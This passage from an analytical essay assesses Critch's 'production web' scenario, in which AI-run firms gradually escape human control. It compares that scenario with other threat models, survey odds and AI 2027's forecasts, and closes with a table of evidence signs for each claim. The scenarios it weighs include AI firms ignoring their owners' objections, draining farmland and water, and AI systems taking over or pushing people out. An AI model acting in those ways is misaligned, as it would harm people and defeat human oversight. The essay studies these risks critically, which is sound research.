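This works only if each route is enough by itself and the routes are largely independent. Unreadable records may not be enough by themselves. If all three routes depended on a legislature that can't pass laws, they would mostly succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 50 per cent.

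### What no version replaces

Critch made versions 1b and 1c by editing the text of 1a, marking additions in bold and striking through deletions. He left the opaque goals unchanged, and the sentence in which farmland, water and oxygen run out is the same in all four versions. The retellings therefore test the early and middle steps much more than the last one.

Every version of the story needs the closed loop, whichever profession loses its jobs first. Someone who gives that claim a 10 per cent chance can give the whole scenario at most 10 per cent, even if every other claim is certain. If each of the other claims has an 80 per cent chance, the scenario's chance falls to 2.6 per cent. Adding more ways for the fifth claim to come true, until it was certain, would raise that only to 3.3 per cent.

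In a version of the story written after 2021, Critch describes a second way the final claim could come true. It requires only obedient AI and some owners who don't mind the outcome.

A claim that doesn't depend on any particular details can also become impossible to refute. If it would fit any evidence equally well, no evidence can support it either. Critch says "eventually" without giving a date. If people still managed most companies in 2040, a defender could say that competition needed more time. If one country kept its firms under control, the defender could say that another might not.

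A claim can ignore details and still be testable. A casino owner can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but he can predict his takings for the year fairly well, and a large loss would be a sign that something was wrong. Critch could also specify an amount and a period. He might predict, for example, that within ten years of AI managers becoming cheaper than human ones, construction firms that require human approval will lose half their market share. If they kept their share, that would be evidence against every version of his story.

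### Why an odd example proves little

Critics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a whole class of outcomes because the one written example looks odd. For example, the free yachts and armed drones in version 1d are not a reason to rule out a slow loss of control in the steel industry.

In 1913 it was reasonable to fear a war between the great powers, even though a prediction that one would follow from an archduke's driver taking a wrong turn would have sounded foolish. Similarly, it can be reasonable to worry about AI even if each specific story of how it goes wrong is unlikely. If competition among AI-run firms could end badly in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1 per cent chance, the total chance would be 20 per cent, and ruling out one of them would leave 19 per cent.

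Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probability by scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, relative to an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Keeping people in charge of an automated economy is such a plan. Still, anyone who claims that it could fail in many other ways has to describe at least a few of them.

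### Forecasts, possibility proofs and threat models

How much a story has to establish depends on its purpose. A forecast states what will probably happen, preferably with odds and a date, and people can check it afterwards. A possibility proof is much easier to provide, because it only has to show that an outcome is possible. One coherent story is enough, even if it is improbable, but the proof fails if the story is missing a step. Critch's 2021 post is mostly a possibility proof. He wrote it partly because his previous post had given no concrete account of how humanity might die out.

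A threat model describes a particular mechanism that could lead to disaster. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) calls such a model conditional if it assumes certain facts about the future instead of arguing for them. His own model assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He then asks how disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms could make one another worse.

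Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe: an extreme concentration of power, a takeover by AI systems, and a loss of control through competition that closely resembles the middle of Critch's story. Even if people lived tolerable lives after losing control, they might have lost any chance of a much better future, which Bales counts as a catastrophe. His argument doesn't depend on a closed loop, so it gives some independent support to the claim that people could lose control, but not to the claim that they would die out.

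Bales compares his method to the way NASA engineers study how a mission could fail. They look for failures plausible enough to be worth preventing, without trying to prove that the mission will fail. But NASA can test its valves and engines and estimate how often each one breaks, which nobody can do for an economy that doesn't exist yet. Bales also leaves out ways AI might help, such as better defenses against hackers, because he wants to study the cases that go badly. That is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

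People easily confuse these purposes. A reader may accept the production web as possible and, a few pages later, expect it to happen, while a critic may reject it as improbable when Critch claimed only that it could happen. Critch has added to the confusion by also giving odds.

### What people say the odds are

Those odds are personal judgments, not calculations from data. In 2021, Critch gave odds of at least 10 per cent for a race between cultures that ends in extinction and about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single AI. These were the prices at which he would trade in a prediction market, if one could pay out after extinction. He added that both figures had fallen considerably in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

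His 2024 estimate of 50 per cent was for "industrial dehumanization", a slightly different event, so it doesn't prove that he became five times as worried. Even a rise from 10 to 50 per cent wouldn't take a large change of mind. In a chain of seven claims, raising the probability of each from 72 to 91 per cent raises the probability of the whole chain from about 10 to about 50 per cent.

Other researchers disagree with one another even about which story to worry about. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in June 2021, reports the views of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 who received the questions. They assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of five explanations:

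- a single hostile AI takes over the world
- many AI systems seek influence and eventually push people out
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want
- AI makes a war much worse
- somebody misuses AI deliberately.

The median answers for the five explanations all lay between 10 and 12.5 per cent, but individual researchers disagreed widely. For each explanation, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while nearly two thirds of the researchers gave three or more explanations 10 per cent or less. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

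The survey didn't include the production web as an option, because the researchers answered in August 2020, before Critch had published it. The closest option was the scenario about goals that are easy to measure. "Other scenarios" received the highest median estimate, 20 per cent, so many of the researchers thought that if AI caused a catastrophe, it might well happen in a way that nobody had yet worked out in detail. That is a reason to look for new scenarios, but it isn't evidence for any particular one.

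These figures also assume that the catastrophe has happened. If someone gives an AI catastrophe a 20 per cent chance, and gives one explanation a 12 per cent chance of being right if it happens, the overall chance of a catastrophe with that explanation is 2.4 per cent.

Surveys of a wider group give an idea of the overall risk. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the median machine-learning researcher in one of its large surveys seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 per cent. Such answers depend heavily on which outcome the survey asks about, and a question about "doom" alone leaves that unclear. For example, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Christiano gave a 20 per cent chance to most people dying within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and 55 per cent to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in that time.

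### How a specific story fared: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent example of a detailed story that people have checked. Its co-author Scott Alexander also wrote about the ascended economy. The story describes, a few months at a time, how a fictional company automates its own AI research and builds superintelligence in 2027. In one ending the race continues, and in the other people slow it down.

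The story differs from the production web because Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and included numbers they could check. They also called it one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added in a note that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true because somebody can give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still expect to wait until the 2030s.

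Kokotajlo had some track record as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a scenario he wrote in 2021 could pass for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. That verdict comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people rarely reread scenarios that failed. If fifty people each write a scenario with a 5 per cent chance of looking prophetic, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will.

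In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's numbers with what had happened by the end of 2025. They concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
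| OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months between the top American companies |

The last row is the most relevant to Critch's argument. A closer race makes it harder for each company to slow down. It also makes a world with many powerful AI developers more likely than *AI 2027* suggested.

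The grade depended on how they averaged the results. They averaged within categories first and then across them. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given 75 per cent, partly because seven of them were about computing power. On one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, because their original graph contained an error.

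The story came out in April 2025 and has AI advance from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would happen after 28 to 44 months, between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat later date than the 65 per cent pace gives, because they thought the growth of computing power would slow.

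Other forecasters also made mistakes in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of predictions for the same year. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the survey's respondents expected too much progress on the bug-fixing test but underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

Interpretations of the story kept changing during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added new methods, because nobody knew what length of task AI would have to complete before a company could do without its programmers.

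Then in November the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors.

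The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found in OpenAI's data on real work inside the company that the length of task its AI could complete 80 per cent of the time had grown far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected. The disagreement is partly due to different evidence, since METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. AI might also speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it fails at long ones.

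In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano now considers a takeover by AI systems possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

Even a story full of numbers can therefore be behind schedule on one measure and ahead on another. People could at least argue about the figures, but they can't yet do that for the claims about the systems' goals. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* said that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The last claim in Critch's chain has the same problem.

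If the early steps of a story come true, that is also only limited evidence for the later ones. If each claim in the production web has a probability of 80 per cent and the first two come true, the chance of the complete story rises from 21 to 33 per cent. *AI 2027* is mostly about how capable AI becomes, so accurate predictions in it would mainly support Critch's first claim.

### Signs to look for

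Forecasters can make a story easier to check by saying in advance what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reviews a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade, and because they haven't, powerful AI is in more hands than the essay expected.

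A sign is useful only if it is more likely when a claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign if the claim is true})}{P(\text{sign if it is false})}.$$

Someone might give the second claim, that firms with people in charge lose business, a 20 per cent chance of being true. Growing sales of AI agents would barely change her estimate, because companies will probably buy more of them whether or not the claim is true. If she puts the chance of growing sales at 95 per cent when the claim is true and 90 per cent when it is false, her estimate rises only to 21 per cent. Firms that drop human approval and then take customers from rivals with the same AI would be much stronger evidence. If she puts the chance of that at 60 per cent when the claim is true and 10 per cent when it is false, seeing it would raise her estimate from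 20 to 60 per cent.

The clearest evidence for the last two claims might come too late to act on. To get evidence earlier, governments would have to run tests, such as shutting down part of an automated supply chain for a week to see whether people could manage without it.

| Claim | Signs for it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI runs companies better than people do | Audited AI-run firms, with robots doing the physical work, undercut similar firms without unpaid human help | New models keep needing people to rescue them from costly mistakes |
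| 2. Firms with people in charge lose business | Firms that require human approval lose market share to rivals with the same AI | They keep their share for five years or more |
| 3. AI-run firms trade mainly with one another | They buy from one another even when human-run suppliers offer the same goods for less | They wait for slower bids and choose the best offer |
| 4. The loop closes | The human labor behind each new robot, chip and power plant approaches zero, and the firms grow while selling less to people | Specialists remain essential for years, or nearly all output still serves human customers |
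| 5. Institutions lose the power to object | Firms ignore court orders and keep trading, or countries drop approval rules to attract them | A court stops a profitable firm that has no human owner, or the rules survive a boom |
| 6. Stopping the web costs too much | Trial shutdowns cause shortages, and governments end them early | Human-run farms, power stations and factories cover the gap |
| 7. The firms give human needs no weight | Firms keep draining water or taking farmland after their owners object, or the owners know and don't mind | AI managers warn people without being asked and give up output to prevent harm |
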